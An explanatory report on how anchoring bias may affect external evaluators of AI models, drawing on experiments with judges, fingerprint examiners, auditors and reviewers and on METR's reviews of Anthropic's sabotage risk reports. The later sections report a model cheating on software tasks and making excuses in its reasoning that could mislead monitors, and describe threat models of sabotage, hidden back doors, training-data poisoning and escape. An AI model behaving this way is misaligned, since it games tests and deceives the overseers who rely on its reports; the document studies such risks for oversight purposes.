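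Englich (2006), in *Blind or Biased?*, reviews her group's work on courts, including the experiment that most resembles outside evaluation. Defence lawyers read the rape case with a prosecutor's demand of 12 or 34 months, then recommended a sentence. Their job was to oppose the prosecutor, and none reported trying to accommodate the demand, but they recommended longer sentences when it was higher. The researchers then showed each prosecution demand, together with the defence recommendation it had influenced, to another group of judges and prosecutors. This group's sentences also followed the prosecutor's demand, and most of the influence came through the defence lawyers' recommendations. A reader of an anchored evaluator's report is in a similar position to this second group, because the evaluator who appears to challenge the developer's conclusion has already moved towards it.

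When the defence spoke first and asked for one month in the shoplifting case, the size of the prosecutor's demand no longer had a detectable effect. In another experiment, better defence arguments didn't reduce the bias, even though participants could tell strong arguments from weak ones. Specialists in criminal law were as easily influenced as other participants. They felt more certain of their judgements, but certainty was unrelated to bias.

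Much of this evidence comes from one research group, but others have studied real judges in other countries, which provides a useful check. According to researchers writing on The Volokh Conspiracy, a law blog, US federal judges who first ruled on a frivolous motion based on the claim that a serious injury case was worth less than their court's $75,000 minimum awarded 29% less than judges who hadn't seen the motion. Settlement offers also influenced awards, despite a reminder that such offers are inadmissible.

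According to Palo Alto University's summary of a meta-analysis of legal experiments, anchoring effects are somewhat weaker in criminal cases than in civil ones. The university also reports that a counter-demand from the other side only slightly reduces the effect of the original demand, and that the party that moves first has the advantage.

### Why people fail to correct for an anchor

Tversky and Kahneman attributed this pull to insufficient adjustment. People start from the number they have seen, realise it is wrong, and move away from it until they reach an answer that seems plausible. Someone who thinks any figure from 25% to 45% could be right will stop at 45% when coming down from 65%, and at 25% when going up from 10%.

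If this is right, incentives and warnings should help because they give people a reason to keep adjusting. Expertise should also help because it narrows the range of plausible answers. A number that is already plausible should have little effect because people have no reason to move away from it.

Mussweiler and Strack instead proposed selective recall, which they call selective accessibility. A judge who has to say whether five years is too long a sentence first considers whether five years could be right. She looks for facts that would justify it, such as the defendant's use of force. She then remembers those facts more easily when she decides on a sentence, so she gives them too much weight.

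On this account, paying someone to think harder may not help much because they will still be thinking about the same lopsided set of facts. A general warning about bias doesn't identify the facts they have overlooked, and expertise may make the bias worse by giving them more ways to justify the number. Deliberately looking for evidence on the other side should help more. Plous suggests imagining an equally extreme number in the opposite direction. Someone valuing an overpriced house, for example, would ask what they'd think if the asking price were surprisingly low.

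The evidence mostly favours selective recall, at least when the number comes from someone else. Payment didn't reduce the effect in Tversky and Kahneman's experiment, and Englich cites work by Wilson and colleagues in which forewarning people didn't reduce it either. Her group also tested the mechanism directly by having participants sort words into incriminating and exculpatory ones after throwing the dice but before choosing a sentence. Those with the high demand recognised incriminating words much faster than those with the low demand. This shows that the anchor made some facts easier to recall, but it doesn't prove that those facts caused the longer sentences.

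Research by Epley and Gilovich, which Englich cites, suggests that adjustment matters mainly when people supply the starting number themselves. *Falsifying the Insufficient Adjustment Model* reports no evidence that people adjust in one direction from an anchor. A third explanation is that people treat the number as a hint from someone who knows the answer. Unlike a dice roll, a developer's estimate can be such a hint, and it may be a good one.

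Selective recall is the more troubling mechanism for an AI evaluator. If she reads the developer's conclusion that a model gives amateurs no useful help with a biological weapon, she may notice the transcripts in which the model made mistakes, remember them better, and choose further tests that produce more of them. Telling her to give the developer's conclusion less weight would come too late, because her own evidence E would already have changed.

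### Why people also ignore good advice

Experiments on advice seem to show the opposite problem. Yaniv and Kleinberger (2000), in *Advice Taking in Decision Making*, had people make an estimate, see someone else's, and then give a final answer. The standard measure in such experiments is the weight of advice:

weight of advice = (final estimate − first estimate) / (advice − first estimate).

If a person first says 12, hears 2 from an adviser and settles on 9, the weight on the advice is (9 − 12)/(2 − 12) = 0.3. This is the same quantity as w, with E recorded in advance. Yaniv and Kleinberger found that people discounted advice relative to their own opinions, and in later experiments people have typically moved about a third of the way towards the adviser. That is less than 0.5, the right weight for an equally accurate adviser whose errors are independent. One likely reason is that people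 know why they hold their own opinion but not why the adviser holds theirs.

These results fit with anchoring better than they seem to, as a comparison of the weights suggests.

| Who judged | What they saw first | Difference in anchors | Difference in answers | Index |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People estimating the African share of UN members | Number from a wheel of fortune | 55 points | 20 points | 0.36 |
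| Estate agents valuing a house | Listing price | $30,000 | $14,550 | 0.49 |
| Judges sentencing in a rape case | Demand from a computer science student | 22 months | Almost 8 months | About 0.36 |

A weight of about a third is far too much for a number from a wheel of fortune, which should get 0, and too little for the opinion of an equally good judge, which should get about 0.5. Anchoring experiments use the first benchmark and advice experiments use the second. People can make both mistakes if the weight they give a number doesn't depend enough on how informative it is.

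People in advice experiments also commit to an answer before they see the other number, and their own answer can act as an anchor. In anchoring experiments, people see the other number before they have worked out an answer. An evaluator who records her own estimate before opening the system card is therefore likely to give the developer's figure less weight than one who reads the card first. The two kinds of experiment used different tasks, so comparing them can't show how much less. Measuring that would take an experiment in which some evaluators see a developer's figure before testing a model and others see the same figure afterwards.

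These experiments suggest that w is between about 0.3 and 0.7, so 0.4 was a reasonable choice. Where w falls in that range matters a great deal. Under the earlier assumptions, a panel of any size is worth at most about 11 blind evaluators if it gives the developer a weight of 0.3, and at most about two if the weight is 0.67.

Evaluators may also come to trust a developer too little. Yaniv and Kleinberger found that advisers form reputations quickly and that a good reputation may be easier to lose than to gain. An evaluator who finds one error in a developer's work might therefore discount its sound results too.

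### Language models as graders

Evaluators now use language models for much of their transcript analysis, and these models can be influenced by things other than the quality of an answer. *Who Verifies the Benchmark?* (Pardasani and Singh, 2026) summarises earlier experiments in which model judges gave higher scores to weak answers that came with fake citations or a note that most people preferred them. Judges also scored an answer higher when the experimenters labelled it "refined" without changing its text. Other work found that GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet favoured their own answers and those of related models. A favourable safety conclusion at the top of a file might have the same effect as one of these labels.

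Pardasani and Singh tested whether judges change their scores when shown which model wrote an answer. They had DeepSeek V4 Pro, GPT-OSS 120B and Sarvam M answer 58 questions, half of them factual and the rest about politics or preferences. Seven models scored the same answers with the author's name hidden and again with it shown, each time in a fresh session. No model scored its own answers.

Some of the reported changes look large. When the author was named, the judge GLM 5.1 scored Sarvam M's answers 7 points higher on questions about the geopolitics of computer chips, and Llama 3.3 70B scored GPT-OSS's answers 1.56 points higher on nine political questions. Pardasani and Singh conclude that naming the author has a negligible effect on scores for factual questions, a marginal one for difficult reasoning questions and a significant one for geopolitical questions.

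The data support a much weaker conclusion. The main results cover 36 combinations of judge, author and question category, and only three have a p-value below 0.05. Chance alone would produce about two, and three or more roughly a quarter of the time if the tests were independent. A standard correction for running 36 tests would require a p-value below about 0.0014, and none of the three is that low. One of the three is on factual questions, where the effect was supposed to be negligible. The largest changes come from smaller subsets of the questions, where a few unusual scores can shift the result substantially.

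The paper also doesn't state the scoring scale, so a reader can't tell whether 7 points is a lot. Its formula subtracts the named score from the anonymous one, so a positive result would mean the named score was lower, but the text treats positive results as rises. Pardasani and Singh call the work a pilot and say that the marginal results need larger replications. Until then, the study is a reason to test grading models for this bias, but poor evidence of its size.

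The judges in this experiment also didn't see anyone's verdict. Learning that GPT-OSS wrote an answer is different from learning that OpenAI considers the answer harmless. An evaluator could test the influence of a developer's verdict by having a model grade the same transcripts with no verdict, with a verdict of "safe" and with a verdict of "unsafe". Each condition would need a fresh session and, because models' scores vary from run to run, several repetitions. If the grades were numerical and the verdicts included different risk estimates, the evaluator could also calculate w.

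Withholding the developer's conclusion is easier with a model than with a person, who can't forget a system card she read last week. A model can grade a transcript without seeing the conclusion as long as nobody puts it in the prompt or in files the model can open. Pardasani and Singh propose a way to prove afterwards that the judge chose its score before learning the author's name. The judge first publishes a coded fingerprint of its score, and reveals the score itself only after learning the name. Anyone can then check the score against the fingerprint to see whether the judge changed it. This proves when the judge committed to a score, but not that it didn't already know who the author was, and a model might still recognise an author by its style.

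### What carries over to a weeks-long evaluation

Participants in these experiments spent minutes, or at most about an hour, on each judgement and collected no evidence of their own. The estate agents were closest to an AI evaluator's situation, since they inspected a house and read a packet about it, but even they had only twenty minutes to look round. An evaluator may spend weeks running tests, arguing with colleagues and watching the model do things the developer had reported it couldn't do. Such strong evidence should shrink the influence of a number she read on the first day, but none of these experiments measured how fast. If her tests share the developer's framing, extra weeks of them would make her more confident without reducing that influence.

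An evaluator's conclusion is also often a verdict, such as "the risk is very low" or "we agree with this claim", so an index based on prices and prison terms can't be applied to it directly. A verdict seen first may still influence a judgement. Plous cites an experiment by Quattrone and colleagues in which randomly assigned essays for or against the SALT II arms control treaty changed readers' opinions of it. If a developer gives a figure, its precision may matter. *How and Why Different Forms of Expertise Moderate Anchor Precision* describes earlier findings that more precise prices pull amateurs harder, while extremely precise ones can backfire with experts.

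The finding most likely to carry over to AI evaluators is that experts don't notice their own anchoring. Estate agents didn't mention the listing price when giving their reasons, lawyers called a dice throw irrelevant after it had swayed their judgements, and the most confident specialists were no less biased than anyone else. Even an experienced evaluator's sincere assurance that the developer's conclusion didn't influence her is therefore weak evidence. Choosing evaluators who resist anchoring isn't practical at present either. In *Measurements of Susceptibility to Anchoring are Unreliable*, Röseler, Weber and colleagues analysed more than 50,000 anchored estimates and found that existing measures can't reliably identify which individuals are more susceptible.

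## Do professional checkers drift towards the conclusion they check?

Participants in most anchoring experiments had minutes to answer and little to lose. Professional checkers have training, set procedures and a reputation to protect, which might help them resist a verdict they have already heard. Researchers have run experiments on fingerprint examiners, auditors and scientific peer reviewers, whose work resembles external AI evaluation.

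### Fingerprint examiners and their own old cases

A fingerprint examiner compares a latent print, the often smudged mark left at a crime scene, with a clean print from a suspect. She decides whether they match, don't match, or contain too little information to tell. In *Contextual information renders experts vulnerable to making erroneous identifications*, Dror, Charlton and Péron (2006) tested whether what an examiner has heard about a case can change that decision.

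The researchers recruited five fingerprint examiners with an average of 17 years' experience, who agreed to be tested at an unannounced time in the following year. For each examiner, the researchers retrieved a pair of prints that the examiner had declared a clear match in a real case about five years earlier. Two other experienced examiners, who knew nothing of the study, confirmed that all five pairs matched. A colleague then asked each participant to examine the old pair, claiming it was the one the FBI had wrongly matched while investigating the 2004 Madrid train bombings. The participants had unlimited time and their usual equipment, and were told to ignore the background information and look only at the prints.

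Four of the five examiners changed their minds about their own cases. Three now said the prints definitely didn't match, and one said there was too little information to decide. The fifth again called the prints a match.

With a sample of only five examiners, the share of all examiners who would change their minds under these conditions could be anywhere from about 28% to more than 99%. The study also had no comparison group that re-examined old cases without the story, and Kassin, Dror and Kukucka (2013) note that examiners who see the same prints twice sometimes contradict themselves anyway. But examiners would have to be very inconsistent for that alone to explain why four of the five changed their minds.

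The story was also unusually strong evidence, because prints that the FBI had matched by mistake would almost certainly have come from different people. An examiner giving her best overall guess should say so, but these examiners' job was to report what they could tell from the prints alone. A court that also hears from the detective needs the examiner's evidence to be separate from his, just as readers of a system card need an evaluator's evidence to be separate from the developer's.

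Dror and Charlton's follow-up, *Why Experts Make Errors* (2006), used stories closer to everyday police work, such as that the suspect had confessed or had been in custody at the time of the crime. Six examiners each re-examined eight pairs of prints from their own past cases, half of them with a misleading story. They changed 4 of the 24 decisions that came with a story, or about 17%. Four of the six examiners contradicted themselves at least once. The 17% rate is probably a better guide to routine work than the 80% in the first study, but it too comes from a handful of people.

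### The Mayfield misidentification

The researchers' cover story was based on a real case. The FBI is part of the US Department of Justice, whose internal watchdog, the Office of the Inspector General, investigated the error. Its report, *A Review of the FBI's Handling of the Brandon Mayfield Case* (2006), explains how several experienced examiners came to agree on the wrong man.

On 11 March 2004, bombs on commuter trains in Madrid killed about 200 people. Spanish police found a plastic bag of detonators in a stolen van near a station and sent images of fingerprints to the FBI. According to the *Chronology of Events Related to the Mayfield Case* in the Inspector General's report, FBI examiner Terry Green marked the main features of one print from the bag. A computer searched the records of more than 47 million people for similar prints and returned 20 candidates from the criminal file. Green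 decided that the fourth candidate matched and, following normal practice, didn't compare the print with the rest of the list. The fourth candidate was Brandon Mayfield, an Oregon lawyer whose prints were on file from an arrest in his teens. Green didn't know Mayfield's name when he decided.

Michael Wieners, the head of Green's unit, had looked at the two prints side by side while Green was still working and told him the comparison looked good. FBI rules required a second examiner to verify the match. Wieners chose John Massey, a retired FBI examiner with 35 years' experience who worked for the laboratory on contract. Massey knew Green had already identified Mayfield. He waited to see Mayfield's original inked prints, then confirmed the match on 19 March.

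Wieners then also agreed, without doing a complete examination of his own. The upper left part of the latent print didn't fit Mayfield's finger and had given him "heartburn from the get-go", but he accepted Green's explanation that it came from a separate touch. Two more FBI examiners looked at the prints informally and noticed differences, but both said they had too little time to study them. One thought he might have mentioned his concerns to Green in passing.

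The FBI put Mayfield under 24-hour surveillance. Agents learned that he was Muslim and had represented a convicted terrorist in a child custody dispute, but they found nothing that specifically linked him to the bombings. Wieners later admitted that if the print had been matched to someone like the "Maytag Repairman", a harmless character from American advertising, the laboratory might have re-examined the match more sceptically.

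On 13 April the Spanish police reported that their own comparison was negative. Green and Wieners re-examined the prints but did not ask why the Spanish disagreed, and two days later the FBI laboratory said it was "absolutely confident". Wieners presented the FBI's case in Madrid on 21 April. A Spanish examiner replied that the prints had eight points in common but differed in several places, including the upper left. Wieners offered an explanation for each difference and left expecting the Spanish to agree. Spanish officials later said that none of them had agreed with him. Three teams at their laboratory re-examined the print and found differences they couldn't reconcile.

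After leaks to the press, the FBI arrested Mayfield on 6 May as a material witness, someone the authorities can detain to secure their testimony. Kenneth Moses, an expert chosen by Mayfield's lawyers and appointed by the court, examined the prints and also concluded that they matched. On 19 May the Spanish police told the FBI that the print belonged to Ouhnane Daoud, an Algerian. The FBI withdrew its identification and later apologised to Mayfield, who had spent 14 days in custody, according to a follow-up by the DOJ Office of the Inspector General.

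### What the investigators concluded about the second check

Much of the mistake came from bad luck, according to the report's *Assessment of the Causes of the Fingerprint Misidentification*. Green had charted 15 features that the latent print seemed to share with Mayfield's. Ten of them also matched Daoud's finger, an extraordinary similarity between two people's prints.

The other five features did not exist on Daoud's finger. They were in blurred or ambiguous parts of the latent print, and none was among the seven features Green had marked before he saw Mayfield's print. The investigators concluded that the examiners had reasoned backwards from Mayfield's clean print and read its details into the smudged one. An AI evaluator could make the same kind of mistake by letting the developer's explanation shape how they read an ambiguous transcript.

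A panel of seven outside experts, assembled by the FBI laboratory soon after the error, said that knowledge of Green's conclusion had "tainted" the examinations by Massey and Wieners. Investigators from the DOJ Office of the Inspector General, however, did not find enough evidence that the verification procedure had discouraged Massey from disagreeing. He declined to be interviewed and had left no notes, so they could not reconstruct his reasoning. But he hadn't rushed, he didn't depend on Green for work or promotion, and several colleagues said he would not have let another examiner's opinion sway him. Wieners admitted that his high regard for Green and Massey had biased his review, but he had not been acting as a formal verifier.

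The investigators also thought it significant that Moses reached the same conclusion, because he was under no pressure to support FBI colleagues. But he seems to have already known the FBI's verdict, which could have influenced him even without any loyalty to the laboratory. In a later presentation, he recalled that after he had counted eight matching features, "my mind shifted toward agreement with the Bureau's identification". The prints were so similar, though, that he might have made the same mistake without knowing the verdict.

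But the Spanish examiners heard the FBI's whole argument and still rejected it, so knowing the first verdict evidently doesn't force a checker to agree.

The investigators were worried about the verification procedure itself, whatever had happened in Massey's case. All the FBI examiners they interviewed said a second examiner hardly ever declined to verify an identification. Wieners had run his unit since 2001 and had never had to settle such a dispute, though the unit had completed thousands of identifications. Disagreement may have been rare because the first examiners were careful, knowing someone would check their work, or because the check caught very little. An examiner who disagreed also had to go to a supervisor, who might have to decide which of two colleagues was wrong. The investigators believed that knowing the first result "could consciously or subconsciously influence the verifier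 in favor of identification". The DOJ Office of the Inspector General recommended blind verification, with some non-matching pairs mixed in as decoys.

The criminologist Simon Cole reviewed 22 known cases in which examiners had attributed a fingerprint to the wrong person. In 12 of them, more than one examiner had vouched for the match, according to a passage quoted in *Circular Reasoning and Task-Irrelevant Information In The Mayfield Case* (Halkides, 2023). Cole took this to support the view that verifiers who know the first result are more likely to confirm an error than to catch it. His count can't establish that, because a list of known misattributions probably leaves out most mistakes that verifiers caught before the laboratory reported them. Researchers would have to plant errors in the cases verifiers check to measure how often they miss them.

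### Auditors and the client's figure

Auditors examine a company's accounts and give an opinion on whether they are fairly stated. They usually see the company's figure before working out what it should be, because their job is to check it.

Joyce and Biddle (1981) tested whether auditors anchor in *Anchoring and Adjustment in Probabilistic Inference in Auditing*. They asked some auditors whether significant executive fraud occurs in more than 10 of every 1,000 companies audited by large firms, and others whether it occurs in more than 200. The auditors' own estimates then averaged about 17 per 1,000 in the first group and 43 in the second. The anchoring index is 0.14, lower than in the experiments on judges and estate agents. But the anchor was an arbitrary number in a question, and an auditor has better reason to take account of a client's figure and may give it more weight than it deserves.

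Kinney and Uecker came closer to the real situation in 1982. Their participants were audit seniors, who do much of the detailed work on an audit. One of the tasks was analytical review, in which an auditor estimates what a figure should be, for instance from earlier years' results, and investigates if the company's figure is too far from the estimate. Kinney and Uecker found judgements consistent with anchoring, and warned that it might be important for auditors to form their expectations without considering the company's recorded values.

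An auditor who sees the company's figure first could miss a problem, like the regulator in the earlier example, because anchoring may shrink the gap between her own estimate and that figure below the level she would investigate. She would have followed the procedure correctly and would have no reason to suspect a mistake.

In a second task, the audit seniors used a sample of a company's records to judge how well its internal controls were working. Kinney and Uecker again found signs of anchoring, and presented a method of eliciting judgements that reduced its effects. A task force of the American Institute of Certified Public Accountants used these results in developing its standard on audit sampling.

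Later experiments suggest that auditors are also less critical of a weak test when its result agrees with the client's figure. Similarly, an AI evaluator might not look hard for flaws in a quick, crude test that supports the developer's safety conclusion, but she would probably look for them if the same test suggested that the model was dangerous.

Data from real audits also suggest anchoring, though less directly. *Archival Evidence on Bias in Auditors' Assessment of Client Risk*, a 2016 conference paper, reports that auditors acted more conservatively when clients appeared comparatively risky, even when the analysis controlled for the clients' actual risk. However, the anchor wasn't a figure supplied by the client, and the result depends on how well the researchers could measure actual risk.

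Accounting estimates resemble a developer's risk estimate most closely, because nobody can look up the right answer. A bank, for example, has to estimate how much of the money it has lent will never be repaid. The US standard on auditing such estimates, AS 2501, allows the auditor to test the process the company used, develop an independent expectation to compare with the company's estimate, or examine events after the date of the accounts. The international standard, ISA 540, offers similar choices, including developing the auditor's own estimate or range. It also requires auditors not to design their work in a way that favours evidence supporting the company's position.

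Neither standard requires the auditor to develop her own estimate before seeing the company's, and she can test the company's process instead of developing one. AS 2501 also lets her call her expectation independent if only some of the methods, data and assumptions behind it are her own. Auditors therefore have an established way to produce a second estimate, but the company's estimate may still influence it. Similarly, an AI evaluator who runs her own tests within the developer's threat model may still be influenced by the developer's conclusions.

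### Peer reviewers and their own first scores

Researchers who submit a paper to a computer science conference can usually reply to the reviewers' criticisms, and the reviewers may then change their scores, but they seldom change them much. At one large conference in 2018, reviewers changed 13% of scores after the authors replied, which probably affected the acceptance of only 6.6% of papers. In *Testing for Reviewer Anchoring in Peer Review*, Liu, Jecmen and colleagues (2023) ran a randomised trial to test whether reviewers change their scores so little because they anchor on the first ones they gave.

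The researchers recruited 108 people who had or were pursuing a PhD and had recently published in computer science. Each reviewed the same fake paper about a tool for detecting untrustworthy products online, with its main result in an animated graph. The 54 people in the control group saw the full animation, in which the tool improved a rating from 2.21 to 2.63 on a five-point scale. The other 54 saw only the first frame, in which the rating rose to just 2.23. After this second group submitted their scores, the experimenter pretended to discover a technical fault, had them reload the page to see the full animation, and invited them to revise their reviews. If these reviewers anchored on their first scores, their revised scores should have been lower than the control group's.

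| Average score | First frame only | After revision | Control group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overall (out of 10) | 5.52 | 5.91 | 6.04 |
| Evaluation (out of 4) | 1.91 | 2.39 | 2.35 |

The graph most directly affected the "Evaluation" score, which rated how well the evidence supported the paper's conclusions. On that score, the revising reviewers fully matched the control group. On the overall score, they closed about three-quarters of the gap, and the remaining difference was not statistically significant. Liu and colleagues therefore found no evidence of anchoring.

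The result is more convincing for the evaluation score than for the overall score. Liu and colleagues measured differences by the probability that a randomly chosen control score would be higher than a randomly chosen score from the other group, counting ties as half, so 0.5 means no difference. For overall scores, this probability was 0.59 before revision and 0.50 afterwards. The 95% confidence interval for the second figure runs from 0.40 to 0.61, which includes the original 0.59, so the trial can't rule out substantial anchoring in overall scores. For evaluation scores, the probability was 0.64 before revision, and the interval afterwards, 0.38 to 0.59, excludes that value. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that scores varied more than they had expected, which made an effect harder to detect.

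There were also hints of anchoring among reviewers who were unsure of their judgement, but each group had only 13 such people. And the trial left out some of the reasons a real reviewer might have for standing firm. Nobody was to blame for the faulty graph, and the participants didn't have to defend their first opinion in front of fellow reviewers.

The anchor in this trial was the reviewer's own score. She had examined the evidence, knew why she gave that score, and then learned that her main reason for doubt was a broken image. Someone who sees another person's verdict first has no judgement of her own to revise, and the verdict can influence which evidence she looks for and how she interprets it. She also may not know the reasons for the verdict, in which case she can't tell when new evidence has undermined them.

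So the trial is relevant to an evaluator who tests a model, records her conclusion and then reads the developer's safety case. It tentatively suggests that experts will change a recorded judgement when the new evidence is clear, which is some reason to think she wouldn't defend her own result and ignore good evidence from the developer. The trial doesn't show how an evaluator would judge a model if she had read the safety case first.

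Two other studies that Liu and colleagues describe come closer to that question. In an experiment by Teplitskiy and colleagues, 47% of reviewers changed their scores after seeing scores attributed to other reviewers, who were fictitious. Changing a score isn't necessarily a mistake, since another expert's opinion is usually worth something, but these scores reflected nobody's opinion. Stelmakh and colleagues found no evidence of herding in discussions among reviewers at a large machine learning conference. In both studies, however, reviewers had formed an opinion before they saw anyone else's.

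### Which conditions does AI evaluation share?

The results are easier to reconcile after comparing the conditions in which each group works.

| | Fingerprint verification at the FBI in 2004 | Audit of an estimate | Peer review | External AI evaluation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ambiguity of the evidence | High for smudged prints | High | Often high, but low in the trial | Low for many single tests, high for overall risk |
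| Feedback about errors | Rare | Often after months or years | Rare | Rare for the most serious risks |
| Main pressure to agree | Colleagues and supervisors | The client pays | Other reviewers | The developer controls access |
| Knowledge of the first verdict | Yes | Usually | Others' scores often hidden at first | Yes in reviews of risk reports, not always in testing before release |

Ambiguity probably matters most. Dror and colleagues mention earlier experiments in which an emotional story made students more likely to see a match between two fingerprints, but only when the prints were unclear. The five imaginary features in the Mayfield case were in blurred areas. Liu and colleagues, by contrast, made their correction as clear as they could and found no anchoring.

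Some questions in AI evaluation have equally clear answers. When the METR staff member attacked Anthropic's monitoring systems, for example, each attack either got past a monitor or didn't. It is much harder to judge whether a model failed a test because it lacked the ability or because of poor elicitation, or whether the remaining risk is "very low". Evaluators are therefore more likely to drift towards the developer's view when interpreting results than when collecting them.

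Feedback could correct this drift, but evaluators get little of it on the questions that matter most. The FBI learned of its mistake only because the Spanish police had the same print and found the man who had left it. A bank's auditor will eventually see how many borrowers default. But an evaluator who wrongly agrees that a model gives no meaningful help with biological weapons may see years pass without an attack and take this as confirmation. Developers and evaluators do learn of some other mistakes quickly. OpenAI, for instance, learned from the break-in at Hugging Face that its restrictions on its agents' internet access had failed.

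AI evaluators' incentives are mixed. Like auditors, they depend on the organisation they check, though often for access instead of fees. Auditors can at least be sued for approving misleading accounts, which gives them a reason to stand up to a client. An outside evaluator can also build a reputation by finding a serious flaw, whereas an FBI verifier who objected could mainly expect a dispute with a colleague. But Moses, who faced no such pressure, made the same mistake as the FBI.

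Evaluators who review a risk report or work inside a developer usually know the developer's conclusion, as Massey knew Green's. Those who test a model before its release may not, but they can still make the kind of error the FBI examiners made. Mayfield's print, not another examiner's verdict, led Green to see features that weren't there. Similarly, an evaluator who doesn't know the developer's conclusion but reads the transcripts with the developer's threat model in mind may see what that model led her to expect.

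## What do published reviews of AI developers' safety claims show?

In its reviews of Anthropic's risk reports, METR publishes its objections and quotes the sentences it objects to. In 2026 it also began listing objections it had dropped. Readers can use these records to look for signs that METR drifted towards Anthropic's view. They can also compare METR's work with a review of a Google DeepMind safety case by experts who had little contact with Google.

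### METR's review of the Claude Opus 4.6 report

In early 2026 Anthropic wrote a report on the sabotage risk from its model Claude Opus 4.6. Anthropic uses "sabotage risk" to mean the risk that a model acting on its own will contribute significantly to a later catastrophe. It concluded that this risk was "very low but not negligible".

METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026) exists in two versions because Anthropic revised its report in response to METR's draft review. The first version covers the draft report that Anthropic sent on 11 February. METR sent Anthropic its draft review on 25 February, and the updated version covers the revised report that Anthropic sent on 3 March. METR received the full text, including five passages that Anthropic withheld from the public, as well as a draft review by an internal Anthropic team. It also asked Anthropic about more than two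 dozen points. On 4 March, METR submitted both versions of its review to Anthropic for clearance. Anthropic could redact sensitive information and also had a general right to veto publication. METR said the process was still a pilot and that it wanted to limit clearance to redactions in future.

METR began with Anthropic's conclusion, the argument for it, and an insider's opinion of that argument. It also worked from Anthropic's list of eight "risk pathways", or ways sabotage might happen. A model might do deliberately poor work across safety research, or sabotage particular projects. It might hide back doors in code for later models to use, or poison those models' training data. It might escape to outside computers, or keep running inside the company without permission. It might also sabotage research at other AI developers, or decisions in major governments.

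METR agreed that if the risk from all eight pathways in Anthropic's report is low, overall sabotage risk is low. But Anthropic's previous report, on Claude Opus 4 and 4.1, included a ninth pathway, in which a model leaks information to sabotage its developer. METR's review doesn't mention this omission, although METR did object that Anthropic had dropped an assumption about other developers' use of Claude. Anthropic may have had a good reason to drop the leak pathway, but a reviewer who had listed the pathways herself before reading the report might have asked what it was.

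METR rated 15 of Anthropic's claims. In the first version of its review, it agreed with nine, mostly agreed with five, was uncertain about one and disagreed with none. It had two major objections. One was that Anthropic's tests for dangerous hidden goals might not be sensitive enough, because models can recognise artificial scenarios and may behave differently in them. The other was that Anthropic had very little evidence of the upper limit of what the model could do on its own.

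METR was uncertain about the claim that Opus 4.6 was very unlikely to be able to hide dangerous goals from Anthropic's tests. It still agreed with the overall conclusion, but said it would have been less confident if the public hadn't already used the model for weeks without a major incident. The lack of a major incident is reasonable evidence against some dangers but poor evidence against those that are hard to notice. A model that did slightly worse safety research, or hid a back door for a successor, probably wouldn't cause a public incident within weeks.

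METR's doubts drew heavily on evidence from outside Anthropic. It listed six kinds of clearly misaligned behaviour, two from Anthropic's disclosures, two from other researchers and two from its own observations. For example, METR had caught Opus 4.6 cheating in 19 runs of its software tasks, compared with five for the previous model, though it warned that its procedures had differed. METR hadn't collected its own data for the review, but having it meant METR could compare Anthropic's account with independent evidence.

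### What METR removed from the review

Between the two versions, METR removed nine issues from its list. Two were significant, six were minor, and METR had already marked one as resolved. METR attributes the removals to Anthropic's revisions, and this is plausible given the objections.

In five of the nine, METR asked Anthropic to explain its reasoning or be more precise. For instance, Anthropic had asserted that poisoned data would struggle to compete with ordinary training data, without explaining why. METR also raised one significant issue of this kind, asking Anthropic to state which abilities a model would need for sabotage, ideally as claims that a test could disprove. A developer can resolve such objections by rewriting the text, so a reviewer who then drops them isn't deferring to the developer.

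Three objections were about substance. The first, which was the other significant issue, was that Anthropic had argued mainly about reinforcement learning, when dangerous goals might also arise at other stages of training. METR also thought that a model could find more ways round security than any single employee could. Finally, it had noticed that Opus 4.6 often made excuses in its reasoning for incomplete work, which might mislead a monitor. Anthropic could have met these objections by qualifying its claims. METR quotes the original sentences but not the revised ones, so readers would have to compare the drafts of Anthropic's report to judge whether the changes were adequate. METR dropped its objection about the excuses but kept them in its list of misaligned behaviour.

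The remaining removal followed new information. Anthropic had tested whether the model could misbehave so rarely that testing would miss it, but distrusted the result because the test hadn't brought out the model's best performance. METR still wanted to know the result, and Anthropic told it privately that performance was low, then added information to the report.

Deference is easier to suspect in changes that METR made before it finished the first version. METR had suggested that Anthropic check transcripts to see whether the model's reasoning mentions its decisions to cheat. Anthropic replied that the reasoning generally does mention them, and METR dropped the point, apparently because of that answer. METR had more evidence in another case, where it downgraded an issue from significant to minor after Anthropic shared details of an automated scan for training tasks that might reward a model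 for seeking power. The scan had failed for 4% of the tasks, but Anthropic had also done a basic human check of those.

Private information sometimes made METR more sceptical. Anthropic disclosed methodological problems in a test of whether the model could complete a suspicious side task unnoticed. These problems meant the model was probably worse at this than Anthropic had reported, which was reassuring, but they also made METR slightly more worried that Anthropic's other experiments had undetected flaws. A reviewer who was merely deferring to Anthropic would probably not have become more worried.

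Only one of the 15 ratings changed between versions. METR moved from "mostly agree" to "agree" on the claim that Anthropic's current training is relatively unlikely to produce a model with dangerous goals. METR also softened one objection. It first wrote that the differences between Opus 4.6 and its predecessor "are significant enough" that the older model's behaviour can't provide strong reassurance, and later that they "are plausibly significant enough". It explained in general terms that it had updated some objections that Anthropic had partly resolved. METR may have softened the wording because Anthropic made a better argument or because METR wanted to be agreeable, and readers can't tell which. When it announced the reviews, METR (2026) recommended the first version, which covers the report as METR originally received it.

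### The survey of 16 employees

Anthropic relied mainly on a survey of 16 employees to show that Opus 4.6 couldn't automate its researchers' work. It reported that none of them believed the model could become a drop-in replacement for an entry-level researcher within three months, even with better supporting software. But three had originally said this was likely, and two had said it was already possible. Anthropic contacted these five again and counted them all as saying no. It explained that they had been thinking of an easier or different threshold, or had become more pessimistic on reflection.

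In March, METR objected that the follow-up might have pressured the five to change their answers. Even if every conversation was fair, contacting only the people whose answers implied danger biased the result, because Anthropic could correct mistakes in only one direction. Some of the other 11 may also have misunderstood the question, and might have given a higher answer if Anthropic had asked them to reconsider.

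METR learned more about the survey when it reviewed another Anthropic report that relied on it. Its *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026), published in May, describes the questionnaire. Employees read at the start that the survey was a main input to deciding whether the model had reached ASL-4, a level in Anthropic's safety policy that requires stronger precautions. The most important question was in a table about abilities "that we don't expect to see" within three months. METR thought this wording might anchor employees and lead them to understate what the model could do.

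The lowest answer on the questionnaire was "unlikely", defined as a chance below 50%. Sixteen employees who each thought the chance was 40% would therefore have given the same answer as sixteen who thought it was zero. METR considered this a significant flaw in evidence for a "very low" risk.

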